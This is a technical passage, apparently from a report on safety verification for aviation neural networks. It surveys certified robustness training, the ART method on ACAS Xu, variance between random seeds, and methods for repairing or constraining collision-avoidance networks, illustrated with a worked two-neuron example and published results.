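Ordinary training minimises a loss L, a number that grows as the output for an example x moves away from the correct label y. To train for robustness, Madry and colleagues proposed in 2018 to minimise the largest loss within a box around each example:

minimise over θ the average, over all examples (x, y), of max L(f_θ(x′), y) for ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and ε for the largest permitted change in any input. The definition of local robustness above used δ for this limit, but ε is the usual symbol in work on training.

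Finding this maximum exactly is as hard as verifying the network, and training would need it for every example in every pass through the data. Training methods therefore replace it with a value that is either too low or too high:

L_adv ≤ max L(f_θ(x′), y) ≤ L_ver.

Adversarial training uses the lower value. For each example, it searches the box for a harmful input, usually by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step to increase the loss and moves back into the box if the step leaves it. The network then trains on the worst input found. Networks trained this way resist attacks far better than ordinary ones, but the search can miss the worst input. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a picture of a handwritten eight. A search with 200 steps and ten random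 restarts found no change within ε = 0.1 that altered the network's answer, but an exhaustive search found one that changed the answer to a two.

Certified training uses an upper bound on the worst-case loss, computed by bound propagation. If the correct class of a training example still scores highest in the worst case the bounds allow, the network is provably robust at that example. The proof covers only the training examples, so developers still have to run a verifier on the test inputs.

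### Interval bound propagation

The simplest bounds are intervals, and most current methods of certified training still use them. Interval bound propagation (IBP) describes each box by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width in each variable:

1. At the input, the centre is the example and the radius is the tolerance: μ₀ = x and r₀ = ε.
2. A linear layer with weights W and offsets b gives the new centre μ₁ = Wμ₀ + b and the new radius r₁ = |W| r₀, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The signs drop out because, in the worst case, all the input changes push the sum in the same direction.
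3. A ReLU acts on the limits of the box. The lower limit becomes max(0, μ₁ − r₁) and the upper limit max(0, μ₁ + r₁). The midpoint and half the distance between them are the centre and radius for the next layer.
4. After the last layer, the program takes the lower limit of the correct class's score and the upper limit of every other score. The usual loss function, applied to these worst-case outputs, gives L_ver.

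The calculation costs about as much as running the network twice, so it is cheap enough to repeat at every training step.

Bounding each score separately in the last step loses information. Suppose the correct class scores h + 0.5 and its rival scores h, where h is a neuron with a value between 0 and 1. The correct class always wins by 0.5, but its lower limit is 0.5 and the rival's upper limit is 1, so comparing these limits cannot prove it. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by subtracting one score from the other, which cancels h, before they compute the last bound.

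They also found that training on L_ver alone was unstable. Their loss mixes the ordinary outputs z with the worst-case outputs ẑ:

L = κ · L(z, y) + (1 − κ) · L(ẑ, y).

Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training. The weight κ then falls slowly, typically to 1/2, while ε grows to its target. Setting this target above the tolerance used in testing sometimes gives better results.

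The two-neuron network from the first section shows how the certified loss can change a model. If the weight w of the second neuron is adjustable, the network computes f(x) = ReLU(x) + w·ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1. The output must again be at most 1.5. The input has centre 0 and radius 1, and so does each neuron before its ReLU. After the ReLU, each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so its centre and radius are both 0.5. The output's centre and radius are both (1 + w)/2, so its upper limit is 1 + w.

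With w = 1 the limit is 2 and the proof fails. Training on the bound lowers w, and at w = 0.5 the limit is 1.5 and the proof succeeds. But if the correct function is |x|, the output at x = −1 is now 0.5 instead of 1. Training made the network less accurate and easier to verify with intervals, but no safer, because the original network's output never exceeded 1.

Real networks have many more weights, and training can often find a combination that suits both the data and the interval bounds. Gowal and colleagues compared their networks with the best earlier ones on verified error, the share of test images that a network misclassifies or that could not be proved robust. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, verified error fell from 3.67 to 2.23 per cent at ε = 0.1 and from 19.32 to 8.05 per cent at ε = 0.3. On the small colour pictures of CIFAR-10, it fell from 78.22 to 67.96 per cent at ε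 = 8/255. They checked these networks with a complete mixed-integer solver, allowed ten minutes per image and counted undecided images as errors. The earlier methods used tighter bounds, so the gain came from the fact that intervals take less computation, which allowed larger networks and more careful tuning. On a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with a thousand classes, verified error was still 93.87 per cent at ε = 1/255.

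### Combining search and bounds

Later methods try to keep more accuracy by using the interval bounds less strictly. SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in *Certified Training* (2022), first searches for a harmful input x′ and then computes interval bounds only for a small box of radius τ around it. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) writes this loss as

L_SABR = max L_IBP(x′, y, τ) for ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε − τ, with τ much smaller than ε.

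The centre x′ stays within ε − τ of the example, so the small box lies inside the large one. Because the small box covers only part of the large one, the loss is no longer a sound upper bound. A low loss makes a later proof likely, but the proof is still needed.

In the two-neuron example with ε = 1 and τ = 0.1, the highest bound SABR can find is 1, for the boxes at either end of the range. This is below 1.5, so the loss gives no reason to lower w, and the network stays accurate. Interval bounds over the whole range still give 2, though, so the proof needs a stronger verifier.

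MTL-IBP, from De Palma and colleagues, mixes the two losses directly:

L = α · L_ver + (1 − α) · L_adv.

With α = 1 this is pure interval training and with α = 0 it is adversarial training.

Müller and colleagues reported in 2022 that SABR beat every earlier method in both ordinary and certified accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tested how much of this progress came from tuning. They ran the same automated search over settings for each method, with 300 trials per benchmark, and verified the best networks with α,β-CROWN. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, showing whichever of the two settings listed for each method and tolerance had the higher certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP is an older method that combines intervals with linear bounds.

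| Method | Ordinary accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Certified accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Ordinary accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Certified accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18% | 55.99% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% | 60.94% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
| SABR | 80.15% | 64.44% | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% |

At the smaller tolerance, the newer methods improve on IBP by more than 8 points in certified accuracy and more than 10 in ordinary accuracy. At the larger tolerance, they have raised ordinary accuracy by 3 or 4 points but have not improved certified accuracy. The 2025 benchmark CTBench had already suggested that all methods reach about the same certified accuracy at the larger tolerance.

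All these figures are somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the custom of the field and tuned the settings on the test images. When they tuned on separate images, the results at 2/255 were worse for every method.

Networks trained with SABR or MTL-IBP also take a long time to verify, as the two-neuron example suggests. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with published settings and measured, at ε = 2/255, the share of test images on which an attack failed and the share for which the fast method CROWN proved robustness. For IBP, the shares were 57.5 and 53.2 per cent, which left 4.3 per cent of images undecided. For SABR, they were 64.1 and 46.3 per cent, which left 17.8 per cent undecided. Most of these remaining images need a complete verifier, and verifying the best SABR networks took 1,585 hours. Reducing the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image cut this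 to 227 hours without changing which networks came out best.

### Collision-avoidance networks

The main result on an aircraft network comes from *ART* (abstraction-refinement-guided training), by Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019). The requirements on ACAS Xu cover large regions of the input space, and bounds over large regions are loose, so ART divides the regions while it trains the network.

In the two-neuron example, a single cut at zero is enough. For x between 0 and 1, the second neuron is always 0 and the upper limit on the output is 1. For x between −1 and 0, the first neuron is 0 and the limit is w. Both parts satisfy the requirement with w = 1, so training need not distort the network.

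ART measures a violation by the distance from the network's output to the nearest output that meets the requirement. For instance, if score y₁ must exceed y₂, the distance is max((y₂ − y₁)/√2, 0). The loss for a region is the largest distance among all outputs that the bounds allow. A loss of zero proves that the network meets the requirement throughout the region, and a total of zero over all regions proves it for the network as a whole. Lin and colleagues add this total to the ordinary loss on labelled examples and minimise the sum.

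ART computes the bounds with DeepPoly, a form of linear bound propagation. In each round, it selects up to 200 regions with the largest losses and cuts each one in half. It cuts along the input variable for which the slope of the loss times the width of the region is greatest, since a cut there should tighten the bounds most. For ACAS Xu, it creates up to 5,000 regions before changing the weights.

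The original training data were not public. Lin and colleagues instead drew 10,000 training points and 5,000 test points at random from the input space of each network and labelled them with the answers of the original network. "Accuracy" in their study therefore means agreement with the original network, which scores 100 per cent by definition. They treated the 36 networks with known violations and the 9 without separately:

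| Networks | Division of regions | Networks proved to meet their requirements | Mean accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 with violations | yes | 100% | 96.10% | 90.38% |
| 36 with violations | no | 94.44% | 94.45% | 87.88% |
| 9 without violations | yes | 100% | 96.25% | 93.82% |
| 9 without violations | no | 88.89% | 94.29% | 86.32% |

Division improved the share of proofs and the accuracy, and raised average training time only from 58 to 69 seconds per network.

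The trained networks gave a different answer from the originals on almost 4 per cent of the test points. These changes do not seem to be corrections of unsafe advice, because the nine networks without violations lost just as much accuracy. The small training set may be part of the reason, because 10,000 points replaced each network's share of the original table, which averages more than 2 million points. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) gives evidence that the requirements did not force the loss. It describes an extra output layer that reorders the scores whenever they break a requirement. With this layer, the networks met nine of the ten requirements and kept 100 per cent agreement on the same kind of test points.

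According to the same paper, ART lowers accuracy by nearly 6 points. The paper's figures for ART, 94.4 and 94.3 per cent, match those that Lin and colleagues give for training without division. With division, the drop is just under 4 points.

It is also uncertain whether the new networks are safer. Nearly all the original networks' violations were of the incorrect requirement about distant, slow intruders, which ART enforced as it would any other. Lin and colleagues report no simulated encounters, so it is unknown how the changed advisories affect the number of collisions or unnecessary turns. The proofs cover only the ten requirements on specified regions and do not establish local robustness elsewhere.

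Even so, the study offers a rare direct comparison with the simpler remedy that EASA outlines, retraining on failures. Lin and colleagues tried this on eight networks that together cover all ten requirements. One version used 5,000 points sampled from the regions where the requirements apply, and the other used every counterexample that the verifier ReluVal found. Both versions failed to enforce the requirements in most cases, and some networks lost considerable accuracy. Training on counterexamples brought no further improvement after 20 epochs.

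A second experiment tested local robustness, but with ground vehicles rather than aircraft. The network predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide, and each of the 500 requirements is that its answer stay the same throughout a box around one input. The published network met 328 of them. A network trained with ART met 481, but accuracy fell from 99.87 to 96.83 per cent. Without division, ART met 420, with an accuracy of 86.3 per cent. Lin and colleagues chose their own layer sizes, so the architecture may explain part of the gain.

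Dividing the regions works well here because ACAS Xu has only five inputs and the vehicle network has six. The Airbus runway object classifier takes 1,024 pixels as input, and splitting each pixel's range once would produce 2¹⁰²⁴ regions. Certified training for camera images therefore has to rely on the looser bounds of IBP and its successors.

### Industrial components

No study of certified training on an industrial aircraft component appears to have been published, apart from work on flight controllers trained together with a stability certificate. Suppliers may have unpublished results.

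Research on runway detection comes close to certified training. Much of it uses LARD, a public dataset with about 57,000 training and 52,000 test images of runways. *LARD 2.0* (2026) lists studies that use the dataset for new detectors, adversarial training, statistical guarantees and explanations of the model's output, but none that use it for certified training. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) includes a runway classifier built for verification, but it was trained without any robustness technique beyond randomly flipping, rotating, shifting and distorting the images.

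*LipSSD* (2026) reports that an ordinary runway detector scored 95.1 out of 100 on unchanged images but only 1.6 to 16.0 under four kinds of attack. The paper proposes a detector that limits how fast its output can change with the input, and measures its robustness by attacking 1,000 randomly selected images.

Airbus has two networks that would suit an experiment with certified training. The first is the runway object classifier that Elboher and colleagues verified while it was still under development. Its images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10, and it was weakest against noise. The lower noise level they tested, 0.05, is about 13/255, which is larger than the CIFAR-10 tolerance at which certified accuracy has stopped improving. That comparison may be too pessimistic, because the classifier has only four classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. On the easier MNIST digits, an IBP network tuned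 by Kaulen and colleagues reached 98.5 per cent ordinary accuracy and 94.0 per cent certified accuracy at ε = 0.3.

The second candidate is the stress surrogate, for which Ducoffe and colleagues named training with a stability objective as the next step. IBP can handle such a requirement. A limit t on the change in output i amounts to two linear conditions,

fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x) ≤ t and fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′) ≤ t,

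so the 81 outputs give 162 conditions at each training point, and the loss can penalise any upper bound that exceeds its limit. The choice of t would need care. Where loads partly cancel out, the true stress can change by more than the limits that Airbus tested, and certified training would then push the surrogate towards a wrong answer. The two-neuron network had the same problem when the bound forced w down.

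### Variation between random seeds

Training starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order. A number called the seed determines both, and two networks that differ only in their seed can differ in robustness. Le and Cao (2026) measured the size of this difference in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*.

They trained ten small networks with different seeds on MNIST and ten more on a NASA set of Mars images, in which the network has to detect frost. Training stopped once a network reached a fixed test accuracy, 99.4 per cent for the digits and 84 per cent for Mars. Le and Cao then ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image. Some of their results were:

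| Images | ε | Mean verified fraction | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The standard deviation of ordinary accuracy was only 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on the Mars images, so accuracy gave almost no indication of which network was more robust.

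The largest figure, 28.9 points, partly reflects the tolerance at which Le and Cao measured. Near ε = 0.007, the mean verified fraction on MNIST falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 added to the tolerance, so a spread of 28.9 points corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.001, or about one seventh, in the tolerance that the networks can withstand. That difference is real, but the spread would have been almost zero at a tolerance where all ten networks were robust, or none was.

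Le and Cao also split the 100 images into two halves and checked whether the seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlations were at least 0.97 on MNIST but as low as 0.31 on the Mars images. With only 50 images in each half, chance can shift a result by several points, which is about as much as the Mars networks differed from one another. The low correlation may therefore be due more to the small sample than to the networks.

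Le and Cao conclude that many published gains in certified robustness are unconvincing, because the 11 papers they surveyed report gains of at most 9.85 points and no confidence intervals. But their own networks had ordinary training, whereas the surveyed papers propose methods that train for robustness, such as SABR. The spread in robustness between networks may differ under the two kinds of training. Ordinary training rewards correct answers on the examples regardless of how far each example lies from a change of answer, so two equally accurate networks can differ widely in that distance. Certified training includes the distance in the loss.

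The evidence suggests that this reduces the variation. Kaulen and colleagues trained their selected networks with three seeds each and found a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points. A spread of 10 or 20 points would probably have shown up even with so few seeds. However, their images and tolerances differ from those of Le and Cao, so a study that trained the same network both ways with ten or more seeds would be more convincing. Kaulen and colleagues also warn that their search trained each setting only once, so a lucky seed could put a mediocre setting among the best.

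A proof about a network installed in an aircraft holds for that network's weights, whatever seed was used in training. The seed matters when developers claim that a change in training improved robustness. Le and Cao's results apply more directly to ordinary training, which most aircraft networks have had. Lin and colleagues mention several runs of ART but do not report how much the results varied between runs. The two versions of the Airbus stress surrogate had 558 and 552 stable points out of 1,000, a difference that could easily come from the seed.

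## Can a network be repaired where a proof has failed?

Researchers have repaired small collision-avoidance networks so that a verifier could prove requirements the original networks broke. Developers can retrain a network on its counterexamples until the verifier finds no more, or calculate a change that provably corrects the error. The aim is to remove the error without disturbing the rest of the network's behaviour. The repairs usually changed a few per cent of advisories or less, although they changed many more in some networks.

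The two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|, shows why a repair's side effects matter. Suppose a new requirement limits the output to at most 0.8 for x between −1 and 1. The network violates it wherever |x| exceeds 0.8, most severely at x = 1 and x = −1, where the output is 1. Lowering both output weights from 1 to 0.8 gives 0.8·|x|, which meets the requirement throughout that range. But it also changes outputs that were already permitted, such as the output at x = 0.5, which falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

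### Retraining on counterexamples

The retraining loop has four steps:

1. A verifier checks the requirement. If it finds a proof, the loop ends.
2. Otherwise, the verifier returns a counterexample.
3. A program or an engineer attaches a permitted output to the counterexample.
4. The network trains on the original data plus the new example, and the loop returns to step 1.

If the loop ends, the proof covers the whole region named in the requirement, however the training arrived at the weights. But the loop may never end. Suppose each round lowers the first neuron's weight w just enough to correct the latest counterexample, and the verifier always returns the point halfway between the last counterexample and 1. If the first counterexample is x = 0.9, the new weight is 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.889, and inputs above 0.9 still break the requirement. The next counterexample, 0.95, gives w ≈ 0.842, and 0.975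 gives w ≈ 0.821. The weight approaches 0.8 but never reaches it.

If the verifier returned the worst violation, x = 1, repairing this neuron would take one round. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) compares an "optimal" verifier, which looks for the worst violation, with an "early-exit" verifier, which stops at the first violation it finds. Finding the worst violation takes more work per round. In the results for four ACAS Xu networks, repair succeeded on all of them with the early-exit verifier but ran out of time on one with the optimal verifier. The repaired networks gave the same advisory as the originals on 99.2 to 99.7 per cent of a large grid of inputs.

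Retraining can damage behaviour elsewhere because the same weights determine the output at many inputs. The risk is greatest in fine-tuning, which continues training on the repair examples alone. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) fine-tuned an ACAS Xu network, stopping the run after 78 minutes. The network then violated the requirement at 650 of the 5,466 test points where it had previously met it. Errors on the points used for training also rose, from 3 to 181.

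Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, try to limit both problems. Their tool measures how well an output meets the requirement by a number s, which is negative when the output breaks it. In the two-neuron example, s = 0.8 − f(x), so s = −0.2 at x = 1. A fast search looks for inputs with negative s, and training then minimises

original loss + Σ μᵢ · max(0, −sᵢ),

where the sum covers the counterexamples found and the weights μᵢ control how strongly each violation counts. The original loss holds the network close to its earlier behaviour. The slow, complete verifier usually runs only once, after the search has stopped finding counterexamples. If it finds one that the search missed, training resumes. The tool gives up after a fixed number of rounds, so it always stops but does not always succeed.

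*Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020) describes a method that adjusts the neurons that contribute most to a violation. It reports success in 98.46 per cent of ACAS Xu repair tasks, taking an average of 6.5 minutes per network. Across these networks and a set of image classifiers, the repaired versions agreed with the originals on 97.51 per cent of inputs.

These ACAS Xu results are more informative about the methods than about safety, because most known violations are of the mistaken requirement about distant, slow intruders. The four repairs with the optimal and early-exit verifiers also enforced this requirement, and a successful repair of this "error" removes acceptable behaviour.

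### Retraining 40 HCAS networks

*Deep Learning Meets Formal Methods* (Muraro, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Padua, gives the most detailed account of the repair loop on aircraft networks. Muraro trained 40 networks on the HCAS tables, one for each combination of five previous advisories and eight values of τ. The networks take the intruder's distance, direction and relative heading as inputs. In each round, the verifier Marabou looked for a counterexample, and solving a small optimisation problem gave a permitted output for it. The network then trained for one pass through the data with ten new examples added. Each round took a few seconds.

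The loop ended with a proof in every case. Accuracy in this table means agreement with the HCAS tables:

| Required advisory | Networks that broke the requirement | Mean rounds | Mean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong right, intruder near on the left | 39 of 40 | 11.1 | 0.87 points |
| Strong left, intruder near on the right | 5 of 40 | 13.0 | 0.43 points |
| Clear of conflict, intruder far ahead | 40 of 40 | 6.7 | 1.18 points |
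| Strong left despite previous "weak right" | 8 of 8 | 44.4 | 2.02 points |
| Six requirements together | 40 of 40 | 13.9 | 1.29 points |

(The text of the thesis calls these losses "0.0087 percentage points" and so on, but its tables show that the figures are fractions, so the true losses are a hundred times larger.)

Some networks lost much more than the average. One fell from 93.6 to 84.6 per cent when Muraro enforced "clear of conflict" for intruders far ahead, and another fell from 99.5 to 91.4 per cent when he enforced six requirements together. But enforcing six requirements took hardly more rounds than enforcing the hardest of them alone, because each round can add counterexamples to all six.

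The proofs also cover very small regions. Seven of the eight requirements in the thesis apply only to relative headings in a band 0.3 or 0.6 degrees wide, starting at 180 degrees. Almost all of this band lies outside the range of −180 to 180 degrees that the thesis gives for this input, so an aircraft system that keeps headings within the range would almost never send such values to the network. The study shows that the loop can converge on small networks within seconds or minutes, but the proofs are little evidence of how the networks behave in actual encounters.

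### Calculating a change to one layer

*Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) describes a search for the smallest weight change that corrects a network's outputs on a list of inputs. Retraining, by contrast, does not limit how far the weights move. The method changes only one layer, so the values entering that layer are fixed for each input. If it is the output layer and the size of the change is measured by the largest change in any single weight, the problem is a linear programme, which standard solvers handle quickly. For an earlier layer, the solver must also determine which later ReLUs are active, as in verification.

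In the two-neuron network with output weights w₁ and w₂, the output is w₁ at x = 1 and w₂ at x = −1. The linear programme is

minimise M subject to |w₁ − 1| ≤ M, |w₂ − 1| ≤ M, w₁ ≤ 0.8 and w₂ ≤ 0.8.

Its solution is w₁ = w₂ = 0.8, with M = 0.2. This is the scaling repair from the beginning, and it's the smallest possible.

The calculation guarantees correct outputs only at the listed inputs. To repair a whole region, Goldberger and colleagues put it inside a loop that verifies the changed network and adds any new counterexample to the list. They tried this on the ACAS Xu network that Reluplex had shown could wrongly give an advisory other than "clear of conflict" or "weak left". The first two repairs changed one weight each and the third changed two. The team stopped the program after several days, while it was checking the third repair. The counterexamples were far apart, which suggests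 that the error was not confined to one small region.

A small change in a network's weights does not guarantee a small change in its behaviour. Goldberger and colleagues changed a digit classifier's answer on single images by making the smallest possible change to the output layer. On average, this lowered the classifier's accuracy from 97 to 87 per cent. When they instead minimised the sum of all weight changes, accuracy averaged 94 per cent but fell to 56 per cent in the worst case. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) extended the approach to changes in several layers.

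Sotoudeh and Thakur found a way to repair a network on infinitely many inputs by solving one linear programme. A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions. Within each region, the same neurons are active and the output is a linear function of the input. The two-neuron network has two such regions, from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 1. Because the output is linear in each region, it stays below 0.8 throughout the region if it is below 0.8 at both ends. Correct outputs at −1, 0 and 1 therefore prove the requirement for the entire range. In more dimensions, it is enough to check the corners of each region.

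This works directly for the output layer. A change to an earlier layer would also move the boundaries between the regions, and the old corners would no longer be the right ones to check. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore make two copies of the network. The unchanged copy determines which neurons are active, and the other copy, with the repaired weights, computes the values. The output is then

N′(x) = N(x) + J(x)·Δ,

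where Δ is the change in one layer's weights and J(x) describes how strongly each weight affects the output at x. Since Δ enters linearly, a linear programme can find the smallest repair or prove that no repair of that layer exists.

The two copies double the number of parameters. They can also make the output jump at the boundary between two regions, which is a serious drawback when the aim is robustness to small input changes. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2023), cited by *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), develops repairs that keep the network's original structure.

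### What the ACAS Xu repair proved

Sotoudeh and Thakur applied their method to the same ACAS Xu network and requirement as Goldberger and colleagues. For a network of this size, they could compute the linear regions only on lines and planes, not throughout the five-dimensional input space. They picked ten planes that contained violations and repaired the last layer in 21.2 seconds. They also used the method to prove that no other single layer could be repaired in this way.

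The repaired network provably meets the requirement at every point of the ten planes. It also gave a permitted advisory at 5,176 of 5,466 counterexamples from other planes. It still breaks the requirement at the remaining 290, so the repair was partial. The network remained correct at another 5,466 points where it had been correct before the repair, but these seem to come from the region where the requirement applies, so they are weak evidence about its advisories in other encounters.

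Sotoudeh and Thakur contrast their result with the several days that Goldberger and colleagues spent on three points. The comparison is somewhat unfair because only the older program attempted to verify the requirement on the full five-dimensional region. Verification would probably take much less time today. The 2026 competition described by Ladner and colleagues allowed 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu task.

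### Adding a local patch

Another way to limit side effects is to leave all the original weights alone and add neurons that are active only near the error. In the two-neuron example, the network

f(x) − ReLU(x − 0.8) − ReLU(−x − 0.8)

has two additional neurons. Both are zero while |x| is at most 0.8, so the output at x = 0.5 remains 0.5. Beyond that point, one of them subtracts exactly the excess, and the output stays at 0.8.

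Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, automate this idea in a method called REASSURE. For each linear region that contains an error, a linear programme finds the smallest linear correction p(x) that makes the whole region meet the requirement. A second small network g(x) equals 1 inside the region and falls quickly to 0 outside it. The patch added to the output is

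ReLU(p + K·g − K) − ReLU(−p + K·g − K),

where K is at least as large as any value of p. Inside the region, g = 1 and the patch equals p. Where g = 0, both terms are zero and the original output is unchanged.

Fu and Li prove that such a patch exists for every faulty region and that the repaired network remains continuous. If g falls steeply enough, the patch leaves distant regions unchanged and does not turn a correct neighbouring region into a faulty one. They do not say how steeply g must fall, so developers still need to verify the repaired network.

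REASSURE cannot repair less than a whole linear region, which can include inputs the network already handles correctly. In the two-neuron network, the region from 0 to 1 needs a correction that reaches −0.2 at x = 1. One of the smallest possible corrections is p(x) = −0.2x, which again changes the output at x = 0.5 from 0.5 to 0.4. Larger networks usually have many more regions, and smaller ones, so the patches are more local.

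Fu and Li tested REASSURE on one HCAS network, which should advise "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. They found 87 faulty linear regions and repaired them with REASSURE and with the two-copy method of Sotoudeh and Thakur. The network's accuracy before repair was 97.9 per cent:

| Regions repaired | Accuracy, REASSURE | Accuracy, two copies, first layer changed | Accuracy, two copies, last layer changed |
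|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.1% | 89.6% | 71.4% |
| 50 | 98.1% | 83.8% | 70.5% |
| 87 | 97.8% | 85.6% | 70.5% |

Both methods corrected every listed region. REASSURE took 2.5 seconds to correct all 87 regions, and the two-copy method took about 26 seconds, mostly to list corners. Fu and Li also checked 79 regions in which the network correctly advised "strong left" for an intruder on the right. REASSURE broke none of them, while changing the last layer of the two-copy network broke 66 per cent.

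The last-layer result is far worse than the one Sotoudeh and Thakur reported for ACAS Xu. The tasks differ, since Fu and Li repaired full three-dimensional regions and required a single advisory. They also measured accuracy over the whole training set, so they could detect damage far from the repair. However, they had no separate test data and were evaluating their own method against a competitor's.

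REASSURE's disadvantage is that it enlarges the network. Each repaired region adds 66 parameters on average, so 87 repairs add about 5,700 to a network that began with about 3,000. The two-copy method adds only about 3,000, however many regions it repairs. If a network is meant to save memory, many local repairs could use up part of that saving.

Work from 2026 has moved towards repairing controllers and checking their effect on motion. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* includes a docking task. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) describes a method for repairing controllers after new obstacles appear, and uses four small benchmarks, including a pendulum and a car on a hill. Neither paper's tests provide evidence about an industrial aircraft component.

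### The correct answer for a counterexample

A counterexample shows that an output is wrong, but often not which of several permitted outputs should replace it. For ACAS Xu and HCAS, developers can consult the lookup table that the network approximates, although a counterexample may fall between its grid points. Christensen and colleagues treat the table as the formal specification for their safety net.

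The repair studies mostly derive the answer from the network itself. Sotoudeh and Thakur chose whichever of the two permitted advisories scored higher in the original network. Muraro chose the permitted scores closest to the network's own. For example, if "weak right" scores 0.6 and the required "strong right" scores 0.2, the closest permitted scores are 0.4 for both. These scores add no information about which turn is safest. The penalty in *SpecRepair* needs no label, because it only pushes the output towards the permitted set.

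All these choices depend on a correct requirement. Muraro's rule that a nearby intruder should reverse a previous "weak right" conflicted with the HCAS table, which helps explain why it needed about 44 rounds. His mirror-image rule requires "strong right" in its description but "strong left" in its formal condition. A verifier can prove either version but cannot determine which one the engineer meant.

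Components without a reference table need another source of labels. For the Airbus stress surrogate, engineers can run the slower simulation on each counterexample. For a camera image with added noise, they can keep the original image's label, provided the noise has not hidden the object. An output-correcting layer needs no labels because it forces outputs into the permitted set, but the requirement that defines that set must be correct.

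Counterexamples are harder to label for the remaining-life estimator from Collins Aerospace. A counterexample to monotonicity is a pair of inputs in which the one with more wear has the longer predicted life. At least one prediction must be wrong, but the requirement doesn't identify which. Engineers could restore the correct order by lowering the estimate for the more worn bearing or raising the estimate for the less worn one, but raising an estimate could postpone maintenance that the bearing needs. They need measurements from worn bearings or a trusted model of wear to choose between these corrections.

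## Can the required behaviour be built into the network's structure?

Developers can build some requirements into a network's structure, so that they hold whatever weights training produces. For the remaining-life estimator, this would remove the labelling problem, because no pair of inputs could produce outputs in the wrong order. But the structure does not make the predictions accurate, and it can rule out functions that the network should learn.

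In the two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the output y had to be at most 0.8. Replacing y with min(y, 0.8) enforces this for every input and every choice of weights. Clipping changes only outputs above 0.8, so the output at x = 0.5 is still 0.5. The clip can be written as a small ReLU layer, since min(y, 0.8) = 0.8 − ReLU(0.8 − y). Clipping cannot make the network more sensitive to its input, but it does not ensure that the output is correct.

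Enforcing a rule that applies to only part of the input space can reduce robustness. For example, suppose the output must be at most 0.8 only when x ≥ 0.9, and the network outputs almost 0.9 just below x = 0.9. Clipping the output to meet the rule makes it drop to 0.8 at x = 0.9, so a tiny change in x can change the output by almost 0.1.

### Reordering the advisories of ACAS Xu

Most ACAS Xu requirements concern the order of the scores, so the final layer has to reorder them instead of clipping them. In *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, Leino and colleagues describe such a layer:

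1. It checks which requirements apply to the current input.
2. If the scores already meet them, it leaves the scores unchanged.
3. Otherwise it searches for a permitted order, and prefers one that keeps the top advisory.
4. It redistributes the existing scores in that order. If the requirements contradict each other at this input, it returns no advisory.

Suppose the highest score is best and the network gives "clear of conflict" 100, weak left 900, weak right 300, strong left 140 and strong right 500. "Clear of conflict" ranks last, which breaks the rule about distant, slow intruders. In the worked example by Leino and colleagues, the corrected scores are 300 for "clear of conflict", 900 for weak left, 140 for weak right, 100 for strong left and 500 for strong right. "Clear of conflict" is no longer last, and weak left is still the top advisory.

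The correction can cause a jump in the scores. If "clear of conflict" had scored 141, the rule would have held and the score would not have changed, but at 139 the correction raises it to 300. The top advisory is weak left in both cases, but the other scores matter too, because ACAS Xu averages each advisory's score over the possible states of the encounter when sensor readings are uncertain.

The layer cannot enforce one of the ten ACAS Xu requirements, the one that limits a score's value rather than its rank. The corrected networks agreed with the originals at every test point, but the originals never broke a requirement at those points in a way that forced a new top advisory. So the test shows that the layer leaves permitted advisories alone, but not whether its replacements are good.

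The layer added 0.26 milliseconds per decision on a desktop graphics processor, which made each decision take up to eight times as long. This overhead depends mainly on the number of classes and hardly at all on the size of the network. For an image classifier with 24 million parameters and 100 classes, the overhead was 0.82 milliseconds.

Leino and colleagues also enforced all 500 local-robustness requirements on the network that predicts collisions between ground vehicles, and accuracy stayed at 99.9 per cent. The layer checks whether the input lies in one of 500 boxes and, if so, imposes the answer required for that box, so inputs just outside the boxes get no protection.

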